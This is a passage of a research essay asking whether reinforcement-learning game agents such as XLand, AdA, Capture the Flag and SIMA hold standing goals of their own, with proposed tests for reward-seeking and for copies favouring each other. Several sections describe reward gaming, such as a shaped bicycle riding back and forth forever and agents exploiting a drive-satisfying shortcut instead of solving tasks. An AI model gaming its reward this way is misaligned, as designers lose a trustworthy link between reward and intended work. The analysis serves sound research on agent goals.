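AdA's behaviour is better evidence than the example of the three cubes that an agent can experiment purely as a means to its supplied goal. Trying combinations is less useful once the agent knows the rules, and AdA then did less of it. An agent with a standing interest in trying things out would probably have continued, at least when doing so hardly interfered with its supplied goal.

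AdA also imitated a teacher early in training, but Bauer and colleagues trained that teacher without special rewards like self reward-play. Experimenting therefore doesn't depend on such a reward. This doesn't show where the 2021 agents' throwing came from, though, because the hidden rules in AdA's tasks gave it a direct reason to experiment that the earlier agents lacked.

Another difference is that AdA receives its previous reward as an input, so experimenters could test what it does when its goal and its reward conflict. They could supply the goal "hold the black cube" but give reward for holding the yellow one. If AdA switched to the yellow cube over several attempts, it would be treating the goal as a clue about reward, as a reward-seeker would. If it kept holding the black cube even after being rewarded for holding the yellow one, it would be following the goal itself. This test wouldn't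 work on the 2021 agents, because they never receive their reward as an input.

Other open-ended training varies the situation without varying the goal. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles. The agent controls motors and thrusters, and in every puzzle it has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. After training, it solved some hand-designed puzzles it had never seen. The agent has no goal input, so researchers can't test whether it would still bring green and blue together when told to keep them apart.

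Its training also shares a gap with XLand's. The program rejects puzzles that solve themselves if the agent does nothing, and it chooses among the rest by a measure of how much the agent can learn from them:

learnability = p · (1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate on the puzzle. The value is 0.25 for a puzzle the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and 0 for one it always or never solves. This makes training efficient, but it again leaves out the situations in which default behaviour would be easiest to see.

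Researchers in 2026 still use the idea of a goal input. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says a goal input lets one policy support many tasks, and recommends that agents combine it with knowledge of objects and physics that they can reuse everywhere. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) describes agents in open-ended reinforcement learning as having no predefined final objective. This means that the designers don't know during training which tasks the agent will eventually face, not that the agent has no goals of its own. For example, the Kinetix agent trained on an open-ended supply of puzzles but had the same objective in all of them.

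## Whether a goal-conditioned policy is one agent or many

Researchers can put two copies of an XLand agent in one world and give the first the goal of keeping the second in sight, and the second the goal of staying hidden. The copies have identical weights, but one can succeed only when the other fails. They could count as two agents with opposed goals, or as one agent that has received different inputs in two places.

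### Two descriptions of the same policy

Fixing the goal in a goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) leaves an ordinary policy, π_g(a | s), which depends only on the state. A network that handles a hundred goals can therefore be described as a hundred policies, each with its own aim. It can also be described as one agent with one aim if the goal is treated as part of what the agent observes, as in the argument that it has one lasting goal.

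A goal-conditioned policy gives every action the same probability whether we describe it as one agent or as many, so no record of training episodes can favour either description. An engineer could train a hundred separate networks, one for each goal, and use the goal input to switch between them. If they were as skilled as the single network, someone who watched one episode at a time couldn't tell the difference. Evidence that the policy is one agent has to come from links between goals, such as whether something it learns under one goal affects what it does under another.

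Philosophers debate a similar question about people. Derek Parfit argued that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard (1989) replies that people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent. A person may have conflicting motives but has only one body, so they have to settle on one action. Many of their projects also depend on their future self to finish them.

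Korsgaard's reasons give little support for treating a whole family of goal-conditioned policies as one agent. The policies for holding a cube and for hiding never have to be reconciled, because the goal input determines which one acts. They also can't share a project, because the environment resets after each episode. Her reasons would apply better to a robot in a world that never reset, where one task could ruin the next.

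Recent writers on language models disagree about what to count. *How to Count AIs* (2026) favours counting by psychological features over physical continuity. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares locating a mind in the model with locating it in each running instance. Instances that run at the same time lack psychological connections to one another and can hold contradictory beliefs, which is a reason against treating them as one mind. But if each instance is a separate mind, then minds begin and end with bursts of activity while the machinery behind them persists.

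### Shared weights, knowledge and memory

Separate processes can run on the same weights, so shared weights alone don't show that a policy is one agent. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) took networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks and tried to disable one task while sparing another, and then the reverse. In one type of network, removing individual neurons didn't separate the two tasks at all, giving a score of 0.00 on their index. Removing particular combinations of activity across many neurons raised the score to 0.47. Networks whose neurons visibly specialised scored between 0.59 and 0.73. Two tasks can therefore use the same neurons and still be largely separable.

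Shared knowledge might seem a better sign that the policy is one agent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently competent goal-conditioned policy contains a model of its environment, which an observer can recover by supplying different goals. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a stiff door opens when a robot pushes it. The observer could tell the robot to pursue one of two options, making the door open more than six times in ten pushes or at most six times. The robot will probably pursue the option it is more likely to achieve, so the observer can narrow down the probability that the door opens by changing the number.

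If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where n is the largest number of stages in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction of the best. With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't act randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly, though the recovered model is less accurate.

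The policy's answers under many goals fit together into one model of the world, but this is weak evidence that it is a single agent. A hundred separately trained networks would also give consistent answers if they were all competent in the same world. A better test would be to train the policy further on one goal after a bridge has collapsed, then see whether it avoids the bridge under the other goals. With separate networks, training on one goal wouldn't change behavior under the others.

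As an exception, Richens and colleagues also found that an agent that aims only at the next state can be optimal even if its policy reveals nothing about the environment's probabilities. A collection of one-step reflexes could therefore be optimal for its goals without containing a recoverable model of the environment.

Memory links an XLand agent's goals more directly. The goal isn't an input to the memory, so the agent can estimate how it would do under another goal without replaying the episode. Stooke and colleagues say this design also forces the agent to separate reasoning that depends on the goal from reasoning that doesn't. When the goal changes during an episode, the policy for the new goal keeps the memory of what the agent saw under the old one. But policies can share a memory without sharing an aim or being one agent, and the XLand agents showed no sign of still pursuing the old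 goal after a change.

### Contests between copies

If copies of a network formed one agent with a common interest, they might help each other even when their supplied goals conflicted. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of the final XLand agent, one every 10 billion training steps, and played each version against itself and every other, making 169 pairings. Each pairing played hide and seek and a version of Chicken in 1,000 worlds, and a game about avoiding conflict for 1,000 episodes in a single world. The agents had never trained against any of these saved versions.

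In hide and seek, later checkpoints were better at both hiding and seeking. The two players were copies of the same agent. Exactly one player's goal holds at every step, so their rewards always add up to 900 over an episode. An agent that cared equally about both copies' success would therefore have no reason to try hard in either role. The copies did compete, which suggests that each was pursuing its own supplied goal. But they had no way of knowing they were copies, so the result doesn't show what they would do if they knew.

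In the game about avoiding conflict, one player had to put either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor. The other had to put the yellow sphere on a grey floor. Both spheres were equally far away, so the only intended reason to choose purple was to avoid a struggle over the yellow one. When paired with copies of themselves, later checkpoints avoided conflict more often, although this didn't necessarily raise their scores. Since the test used only one world, it can't rule out that the agent had instead developed a preference for purple, or for the purple sphere's side of the room. Swapping the colours and positions would show whether it had.

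Chicken gave both players the same goal, with one cooperative option and two options for dominating the other player. Stooke and colleagues describe the payoffs as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Dominate | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

When checkpoints played against copies of themselves, cooperation increased over training. They tended to dominate checkpoints from very early in training.

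This may have a simpler explanation than loyalty, which is that a skilled partner makes cooperation easy and domination hard, while an unskilled partner does the reverse. To dominate, a player must see a yellow pyramid while the other player doesn't. To cooperate, it needs the other player to see the pyramid, and some other objects must also meet certain conditions. Stooke and colleagues likewise suggest that cooperation requires both sides to be capable. The 2 in the table means that a player has two ways of satisfying its goal, not that it earns twice the reward, because XLand never gives more than 1 per step.

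The agents also had little chance of recognising their copies through their cameras. They could have learned from games with earlier generations that competent players are easier to work with than to fight. To test for loyalty, experimenters could pair a checkpoint with an equally skilled agent from a separate training run. If the checkpoint cooperated as much with that agent as with its copies, the partner's skill would explain the cooperation.

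Language models can be told who they are playing. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a two-player game in which each player received 10 points a round and could put some or all of them into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point contributed returned 0.8 to each player, a net gain of 0.6 for the pair. A model that valued its opponent's points as much as its own would therefore contribute everything.

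Telling models that they were playing against themselves changed how much they contributed, but the direction of the change depended on the prompt. In the first experiment, when both players were instructed to prioritise collective welfare, models contributed less on average if they were told the opponent was themselves. The opponent was actually a different model, so the difference can only have come from what they were told. This is evidence against a general tendency to cooperate more with copies, at least in these 2025 models.

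### One planner or many reflexes

The network might contain one planner that predicts the results of possible actions and compares them with whatever goal is in its input. Or it might contain many reflexes, each linking a goal and a situation directly to an action. A planner would make the family of policies look much more like one agent, because the network would use the same reasoning for every goal.

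*The syntax and semantics of goals* describes how experimenters distinguish goals from habits in animals. They move the water in a maze and see whether a rat soon stops going to the old place. If it does, it has combined its goal with new knowledge. Another test is whether the rat can combine several goals. Suppose it knows one route that collects a small blue cheese on the way to a big one, and another that collects a small pink cheese on the other side. Averaging the routes could take it straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. A planner would combine the goals first, then look for a route that collects all three cheeses.

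Reinforcement learning can produce a planner without anyone building one in. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers could decode from the network's activity where it would later move and push boxes. These plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they improved when the agent had to wait before moving.

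Editing the plans also changed what the agent did. In levels with a short and a long path, edits to the network's last layer made the agent take the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits. Similar edits to the route of a box worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random edits. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) locates parts of a Sokoban network that represent particular directions of movement, in the hope that such work will help identify a model's goal. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports planning-like behaviour in agents that forage and avoid predators. But a Sokoban agent always has the same task, so its planner might not work for any other goal.

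In *Searching for Goals*, Thomas Bush looked for changeable goals inside a network of about five million weights, trained to play Craftax with a fixed reward for achievements and no goal input. Simple probes could predict the agent's likely subgoals from its internal activity, but equally simple probes did about as well from the observation alone. When Bush added the directions from the first probes to the agent's internal activity, the agent didn't pursue other goals.

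Changing the weights worked better. Bush trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while discouraging large changes to the weights. When only the 500 to 50,000 weights that had changed most were copied into the original agent, it performed as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. Each goal seemed to have its own set of weights, with no common set that could be redirected to any goal. Bush concluded that the agent had at least partly retargetable reflexes but no retargetable long-range reasoning.

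The failed probes are weak evidence that the agent lacked internal goals, because the best next step in Craftax is often obvious from the observation. The transplanted weights also reflected new training, so they may have added a habit instead of redirecting an old one. Since the agent never received different goals as input, training did little to encourage a planner that could switch between goals.

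A network that receives its task as input can fall between one agent and many. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on up to 15 tasks and found that the networks reused patterns of activity across tasks. For example, one task required answering in a remembered direction and another in the opposite direction. The network stored both answers in the same ring of stable states, and the task input changed how the network reached those states. Much larger networks still shared such patterns, so limited size doesn't explain the sharing. A network can therefore use many of the same parts for different goals without having a general planner.

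The best evidence for something like a goal slot comes from a language model. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model lists of small tasks, such as checking for palindromes. They found that the output of 122 attention heads, components that gather information from earlier text, represented the next task. Copying that output from a Python program into a C++ one made the model carry out the same task in C++ up to 96% of the time.

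The model kept rereading the task description and comparing it with the code written so far, rather than holding the goal in a lasting internal state. When the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 attention heads read from the description, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that this counts as having a goal on some philosophical accounts, but not on those that require one continuously maintained state. The result suggests that different goals share the same machinery, and that the text determines which one the model currently pursues. The experiments covered short coding tasks, so they don't show that one planner handles everything the model does.

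### What depends on the answer

If a network has one planner, a standing goal would most naturally belong to the planner and affect every task. If the network is a collection of reflexes, the same behaviour might come from many separate habits. Both cases could meet the definition of a standing goal, but a test on a few goals would be better evidence about the rest if the network has one planner.

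Suppose experimenters test a robot on 20 goals, chosen at random from thousands, and it never detours to the yellow ball. If a single planner valued the ball enough to detour under any goal, they would almost certainly have seen a detour. But if separate reflexes caused detours for 14% of the goals, a random sample of 20 would include none of those goals about one time in 20. Experimenters who don't know how the network works should therefore test many dissimilar goals, especially ones unlike those in training.

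Policies with different supplied goals could also work together without being one agent. If each also had a standing goal of getting the ball onto the roof, one could carry it to the stairs while pursuing its supplied goal, and another could take it up later, provided the environment didn't reset in between. They wouldn't need to recognise each other or share a memory, because they would have the same standing goal.

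## Whether an evolved internal reward is a goal of the agent

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents, which came three years before the XLand agents, had something close to built-in preferences. Each agent had its own table of rewards for various game events, and the table evolved during training. The agents had no goal input, because their task was always to win. But their rewards came from other things, such as tagging opponents, so it isn't obvious whether a trained agent's goal is to win, to tag opponents, or neither.

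### Thirty agents with thirty reward tables

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) studies agents in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A player scores a capture by touching the flag in the other team's base, carrying it home and touching their own flag, which must be there at the time. Tagging an opponent makes them drop any flag they are carrying and, after a delay, returns them to their own base. The team with more captures wins. Each agent sees only its own screen and acts 15 times a second, so a match lasts 4,500 steps.

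An agent rewarded only with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss must work out from that one number which of its 4,500 actions helped. Agents trained this way learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each of 30 agents an internal reward, a table of values for 13 events that did not include winning. Eight values started out positive, including those for picking up a flag and tagging an opponent, and five started out negative, including those for being tagged and for a capture by the other team.

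Training then had two objectives for each agent p:

inner: maximise the average of Σ γᵗ · wₚ(event at step t)

outer: maximise the probability that p's team wins

Here wₚ is the agent's table and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Reinforcement learning optimizes the inner objective by changing the network's weights, while *population-based training* optimizes the outer one. From time to time, the program uses past results to estimate an agent's chance of beating another from the population. If this is below 70%, the weaker agent receives a copy of the stronger one's network, table and learning settings. Each copied table entry then has a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down, and the agent plays 1,000 matches before its table can change again.

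A change of 20% can't change a number's sign. The designers chose the signs at the start, so evolution could make tagging more or less rewarding but could never produce an agent that was rewarded for being tagged.

### How the rewards changed

A team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per match than a team of two people on maps that neither side had seen. After practising against a pair of agents for 12 hours, two professional games testers won only 25% of matches on random maps. On one fixed map, however, they learned to win consistently by avoiding the routes the agents usually took.

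The evolved tables seem to have contributed to this skill. In "fetch", a version of the game without opponents, agents that trained in a population with Quake's standard points as rewards captured 14 flags per match. Agents that differed only in having evolved rewards captured 23. The full agent, which also had a memory that worked at two speeds, captured 37.

Over training, the reward for picking up the flag shrank, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for enemy captures doubled. Agents also defended their own base more towards the end, which Jaderberg and colleagues note is consistent with the larger penalty. But the agents' opponents were improving too, which could have made defence more useful whatever the internal rewards were.

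Some of the changes may also have been luck. The program copies tables and networks together, so a mediocre table can spread because its agent has a good network. Four increases of 20% double an entry (1.2⁴ = 2.07). Over 450,000 matches, with at least 1,000 between changes, an entry could change up to about 22 times on average, so chance alone could double some entries. One could measure how much the changes mattered by training some new agents with the final table held fixed and others with an early table.

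### Why an agent's reward might differ from its designer's aim

Researchers had already asked what reward a learning agent should have if its designer cares about something else. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call the designer's measure "fitness" and define the optimal reward function as

r* = the r for which an agent that learns from r achieves the highest average fitness

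where the average is over a range of environments. In one of their examples, an agent lives in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for each step on which it isn't hungry. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and all those that beat the best reward based on fitness alone penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04 per step. Some other rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

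Tagging is like water in this example because it scores no captures itself but makes them easier. A perfect learner would discover this without a separate reward, which suggests that internal rewards help mainly because agents are limited. Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested this idea in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) with a simulated bird that hunts for worms in three corridors. In one version, the bird couldn't see a worm until it reached it and couldn't remember where it had already looked. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps. With the best internal reward, it ate one about every 13 steps, even though that reward weighted doing things it hadn't done recently almost seven times as heavily as eating.

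In another version, the bird could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The advantage of an internal reward disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would do best with its designer's reward. An internal reward that helps a weak agent might therefore make a stronger one do worse, depending on the reward's form.

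### When extra reward changes what is best to do

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are harmless. Potential shaping, which makes rewards hard to infer from behaviour, adds to every move from s to s′ the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

According to the theorem, the extra reward doesn't change which policies are best, whatever potential Φ(s) the designer gives each state.

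The proof takes one step. Let Q*(s, a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s. It equals the average of r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′). Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The best returns under the new reward must satisfy this equation, so they equal Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the ranking of actions doesn't change. The paper also proves that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless more is known about the environment.

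Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the danger with a bicycle that has to travel along a row of positions to a goal worth 100 points. Each move loses 1 point, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. The bicycle can then earn 1 point per round trip by riding back and forth forever, which eventually adds up to more than it would earn by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal, each move back also subtracts 3, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did originally.

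Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with a potential-based reward learns exactly as it would without that reward if the potential were added to its initial value estimates. The reward therefore changes the agent's starting point for learning without giving it a new goal.

The reward for tagging doesn't have this form, because an agent earns it by tagging an opponent but no entry in the table cancels it when that opponent returns to play. An agent that maximised its table might therefore keep tagging the same opponent when it should be going for the flag. Discounting adds to the conflict between maximising the table and winning. Selection for winning counts a capture equally whenever it happens, but with a discount of 0.99 per step, a capture 10 seconds away is worth only 22% of its full value, and one 30 seconds away about 1%.

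### Learned rewards after Capture the Flag

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced the table with a neural network that computes rewards from an agent's whole lifetime so far. Each new agent started with random weights, and only the reward network carried over between lifetimes. In one environment, object A could be good or bad, B was never good and C was never bad. The learned reward led new agents to try both A and C, then return to whichever was better.

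The reward network still worked when the researchers reversed the agents' controls, swapping left with right and up with down, and when the agents used a different learning algorithm. Policies transferred by other methods did poorly with reversed controls. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the reward captured "what" an agent should strive to do, whereas a policy captures "how". This is a good reason to regard a learned reward as a description of a goal. But the reward affected these agents only through learning, so it wouldn't direct an agent whose weights had stopped changing.

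Similar methods are now used to train language models. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) had a small language model write reward formulas that combined task success with scores for the early, middle and late steps of an attempt. Other models were trained with these formulas, and the model that wrote the formulas was rewarded for their success on separate tasks. On types of household task absent from training, models trained with the chosen formula succeeded 65.0% of the time, compared with 29.7% for models rewarded only for success. A version that copied the best model after each round, as in population-based training, reached 76.4%.

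A search of this kind can't protect against problems that don't arise during it. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for useful drives in small worlds of keys and doors. The search selected a reward for new views and for the first time in each episode that the agent picked something up, dropped something, or operated a door or box. This reward helped on a task the search hadn't used. Metoyer then trained new agents with an extra action that satisfied every drive at once. Their success rate, averaged over training, fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents with no drives.

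The drives' reward was the fall in a measure of unmet need, so it could total at most about 0.64 per episode. This reward is close to the potential form, so the agents couldn't earn endless reward by repeating the action. The agents collected nearly all of the 0.64 but usually didn't learn the task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), an earlier study, found a similar failure with a hand-designed reward, even though solving the task was the best policy under that reward.

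Metoyer's agents were probably not pursuing the shortcut. Late in training, they used it on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random actions, so they may have failed to learn. They also trained with the shortcut available, so the experiment tests the reward rather than the goals of a fully trained agent.

### The table, the selection or the network

A goal of the Capture the Flag agents could lie in the table of rewards, the selection for winning, or the trained network. The table is the easiest to read, but it records what training rewarded, and the network may have learned something else. The selection for winning happens outside the agents, in the program that compares them. It explains why they have the rewards they do, much as natural selection explains why animals enjoy food, but no agent was rewarded for the win itself. Whether an agent has a standing goal depends on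 what the trained network does.

In these agents, however, the table can affect behaviour after training because the network receives its previous reward as an input. The agents have no direct access to the list of events, so they can use this input to detect that a tag succeeded or that a teammate out of sight captured a flag. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that also receives its internal reward as an observation.

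Experimenters could use this input to look for reward-seeking by keeping the weights fixed and replacing the reward after each tag with zero. If the agent kept tagging as before, its tagging would not depend on receiving the reward. If it tagged less, it might have been seeking reward, but it might also have taken the zeros to mean that its tags were missing their targets.

### A match where tagging costs the win

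Tagging usually helps a team win, so frequent tagging doesn't show that an agent values it for its own sake. When Jaderberg and colleagues discarded enough tags to cut the agents' tagging accuracy from 80% to 40%, the agents' win rate against a scripted team fell from 100% to 90%. The fetch task comes closest to separating tagging from scoring, because it has nobody to tag. Agents trained on the full game captured 37 flags per match in fetch, and agents trained only on fetch captured 44. The agents trained on the full game could therefore pursue flags without opponents, but the scores don't show whether they lost time looking for someone to tag.

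A better test would make tagging harmful under rules the agent already knows. Suppose the score is tied near the end of a match on a small map. The agent's teammate is about to take the enemy flag, and the only opponent who could interfere is next to the agent, far from the teammate. Tagging this opponent would send them back to their base, where they could stop the teammate, and would cut the chance of a winning capture from, say, 0.9 to 0.3.

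Quake's standard points give 1 for tagging an opponent without the flag and 5 for a teammate's capture. If the capture is 10 seconds away, the tag costs 0.6 × 5 × 0.99¹⁵⁰ = 0.66 points, which is less than the 1 point it earns. If the capture is 5 seconds away, the cost is 0.6 × 5 × 0.99⁷⁵ = 1.41 points. Different aims would therefore lead to different choices:

| What the agent pursues | Capture 5 seconds away | Capture 10 seconds away |
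|---|---|---|
| Winning | Doesn't tag | Doesn't tag |
| The rewards in its table | Doesn't tag | Tags |
| Tagging, at almost any price | Tags | Tags |

Experimenters would use the agent's own evolved table in place of Quake's points. They would also have to check that the agent foresaw the harm, since an agent that tagged in both cases might not know where the opponent would reappear. The agent's network estimates future reward, and a sharp fall in this estimate after the tag would suggest that the agent recognised the harm. In a control match, the opponent could reappear somewhere harmless.

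Even if an agent knowingly gave up the win to tag an opponent, it would have done so in the only task it ever learned. To find out whether tagging was a standing goal, researchers would have to train similar agents with a goal input and see whether they still chased opponents when told to guard a flag or stay out of sight.

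## How game agents fill in instructions that leave things open

If a player tells a game agent to get some wood, any nearby tree will do, so the agent has to choose one. Suppose it always cuts down an oak, even when a birch is just as near. This doesn't meet the definition of a standing goal, because the agent has followed the instruction and given up nothing. But something other than the instruction must determine its choice of oak.

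The agent may have copied a habit from human players, who perhaps fell oaks because they are easier to spot. It may have guessed that this player wants oak. Or it may favour oak itself, whatever the player wants. Two changes to the test help to separate these explanations:

| Change | Copied habit | Guess about the player | Preference for oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player has mentioned building a birch canoe | Fells the oak | Fells the birch | Fells the oak |
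| The oak is much further away, and human players usually take the nearer tree | Fells the birch | Fells the birch | Fells the oak |

The table is simplified. An agent with a weak preference for oak would bring another wood if the oak were far enough away, and an agent can use the hint about the canoe only if it understands the hint. The explanations also overlap, because people who carry out requests guess what the speaker wants, and an agent that copies them copies their guesses. An agent that brings oak for the canoe has still brought wood, so whether it gave up any success depends on whether its supplied goal is the player's sentence or what the player meant by it.

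### Learning from human play

The first SIMA agent receives a game's screen image and an instruction such as "collect carbon", then operates a virtual keyboard and mouse. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) explains that it learned by imitation, predicting what a human player would do next. It was trained without reward, so arguments about what reward reinforces don't apply to it directly, but it could still pick up any regularity in how people play.

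DeepMind collected the recordings in two main ways. In one, people played freely, then rewatched their play and wrote instructions that would have led to those actions (Google DeepMind, 2024). In the other, one person gave live instructions while another controlled the character.

Labels that people write afterwards lose information. Someone building a cabin might fell an oak and later label the recording "chop down a tree". The label leaves out why they chose the oak, but the recording shows that they chose it. From many such recordings, an agent can learn which trees people fell without learning why. When instructions are given live, the person at the controls has to interpret the request before acting, so the agent learns to copy people's interpretations of requests as well as their habits.

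Some of the habits are unhelpful. On a set of tasks in the space game No Man's Sky, experienced players who had contributed training data succeeded only 60% of the time. The judges failed anyone who did something irrelevant first, such as one player who opened the starship menu when told to recharge a mining beam. An agent that copied this habit might open the menu under many instructions, which an observer could mistake for an interest in starships.

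SIMA succeeded on 34% of the same tasks. A version trained and tested without language succeeded on 11%, so an agent could reach about a third of SIMA's success rate by doing what players tend to do in each scene. Sometimes the scene makes the task obvious, as when it contains a carrot, a knife and a cutting board. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) likewise argues that a robot's success alone can't show that it followed the instruction.

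The gap between 34% and 11% is good evidence that SIMA uses its instructions, but it doesn't show how SIMA chooses between options when the instructions leave them open. If the version without language cut down oaks and birches in the same proportions as SIMA does when asked for wood, habit would be enough to explain SIMA's choice.

SIMA also uses a technique called classifier-free guidance to strengthen the effect of language. The agent scores the possible actions with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference:

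guided score = score with instruction + λ · (score with instruction − score without)

The scores work like logarithms of probabilities. In terms of the earlier split between habit and instruction, guidance raises the instruction's factor to the power 1 + λ and leaves the habit's factor alone. Suppose that "get some wood" fits either tree nine times as well as it fits a rock:

| | Goes to oak | Goes to birch | Goes to rock |
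|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| "Get some wood", no guidance (λ = 0) | 64% | 21% | 14% |
| "Get some wood", with guidance (λ = 1) | 74% | 25% | 2% |

With guidance, the agent almost never chooses the rock, but it is still three times as likely to choose the oak as the birch. SIMA followed instructions substantially better with guidance in DeepMind's research environments, but guidance can't weaken an agent's habit of favoring one of two actions that fit the instruction equally well.

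Other game agents also depend on human play. *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent that learned basic actions from 1,731 hours of play, then trained on 200 hours of instruction-following and 15 hours of reasoning. Nearly 90% of those hours came before the stage that tied its actions to language. *GameWorld* (2026) mentions NitroGen, which extracts players' actions from online gameplay videos.

### What Gemini and reinforcement learning add

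SIMA 2 is built around Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models (SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025). The team trained it mostly on human gameplay, mixed with some of Gemini's ordinary training data. For a small number of recordings, the larger Gemini Pro model added reasoning and dialogue to match what the player did. Finally, the team trained SIMA 2 with reinforcement learning on tasks that each combined a saved game state, an instruction and a program to check success.

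Any of these stages could supply a detail missing from an instruction. Gemini has general knowledge, including what people usually want from a tree, and the recordings contain players' habits. The added reasoning is a less reliable guide to why anyone made a choice, because Gemini Pro wrote it to fit actions a person had already taken.

Reinforcement learning can leave an inherited habit in place. A program that checks whether the agent has collected wood will usually accept wood from any tree, so always choosing oak doesn't reduce the agent's reward unless oak takes longer. The tasks had time limits, which favour quicker choices. Some also gave extra rewards for following instructions closely, which could correct a habit that conflicted with the wording but not one that the wording allowed.

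Combining a language model with gameplay training works well. SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in the games it had trained on, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). These tests were harder than the ones SIMA 1 originally faced. In Minecraft, which neither agent had trained on, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories and SIMA 1 in two. Without gameplay training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks in the training games and Gemini Pro 7.0%, so a language model's general knowledge is far from enough to play them well.

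All these figures measure competence. Any acceptable way of completing a task counts as a success, so the figures can't show whether an agent prefers one way to another.

### The ripe tomato and the sketched tree

In one demonstration, a user told SIMA 2 to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato". The agent wrote in its internal reasoning that this meant the red house down the street, and went there. This is good evidence that SIMA 2 can work out what a user means. It doesn't show whether the agent has preferences of its own, because the instruction, though indirect, left little open. Experimenters could check whether the written reasoning guides the agent's choice by changing "red" to "green" in it and seeing which house the agent walks to.

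Another user sketched a tree and asked SIMA 2 to find an object of that kind and interact with it "in an appropriate way". SIMA 2 found a tree and chopped it down, though it could have climbed it or walked around it. Like the XLand agent that took its pyramid to a sphere instead of an orange floor, it chose among outcomes that its supplied goal allowed. Players of survival games usually want wood, so chopping is both their common habit and a sensible guess at what the user meant.

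Experimenters could separate the two by telling the agent that the user looks after an orchard and giving it a watering can as well as an axe. If it watered the tree, it would be using what it knew about the user. If it still chopped the tree down, they could test for a preference by sending it on unrelated errands with trees slightly off the route, to see whether it detoured to chop them down.

A third demonstration paired SIMA 2 with Gemini Pro, which reviewed the recent video and gave SIMA 2 its instructions. The user asked the pair to do the opposite of every later command. When the user said "Go right", the agent said it would go left. It chose the conventional opposite, although standing still would also have satisfied "not going right".

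When the user said it had been nice to play, the agent replied that it had not enjoyed playing. The agent was following an instruction to do the opposite, so its reply is not evidence of whether it enjoyed playing. For the same reason, asking such an agent what it prefers is a poor way to learn its preferences.

### Asking instead of guessing

An agent can also ask the user about details an instruction leaves open, as the SIMA Team report that SIMA 2 can do. Asking suggests that the agent is treating the detail as the user's to decide, but the agent may only be following a routine.

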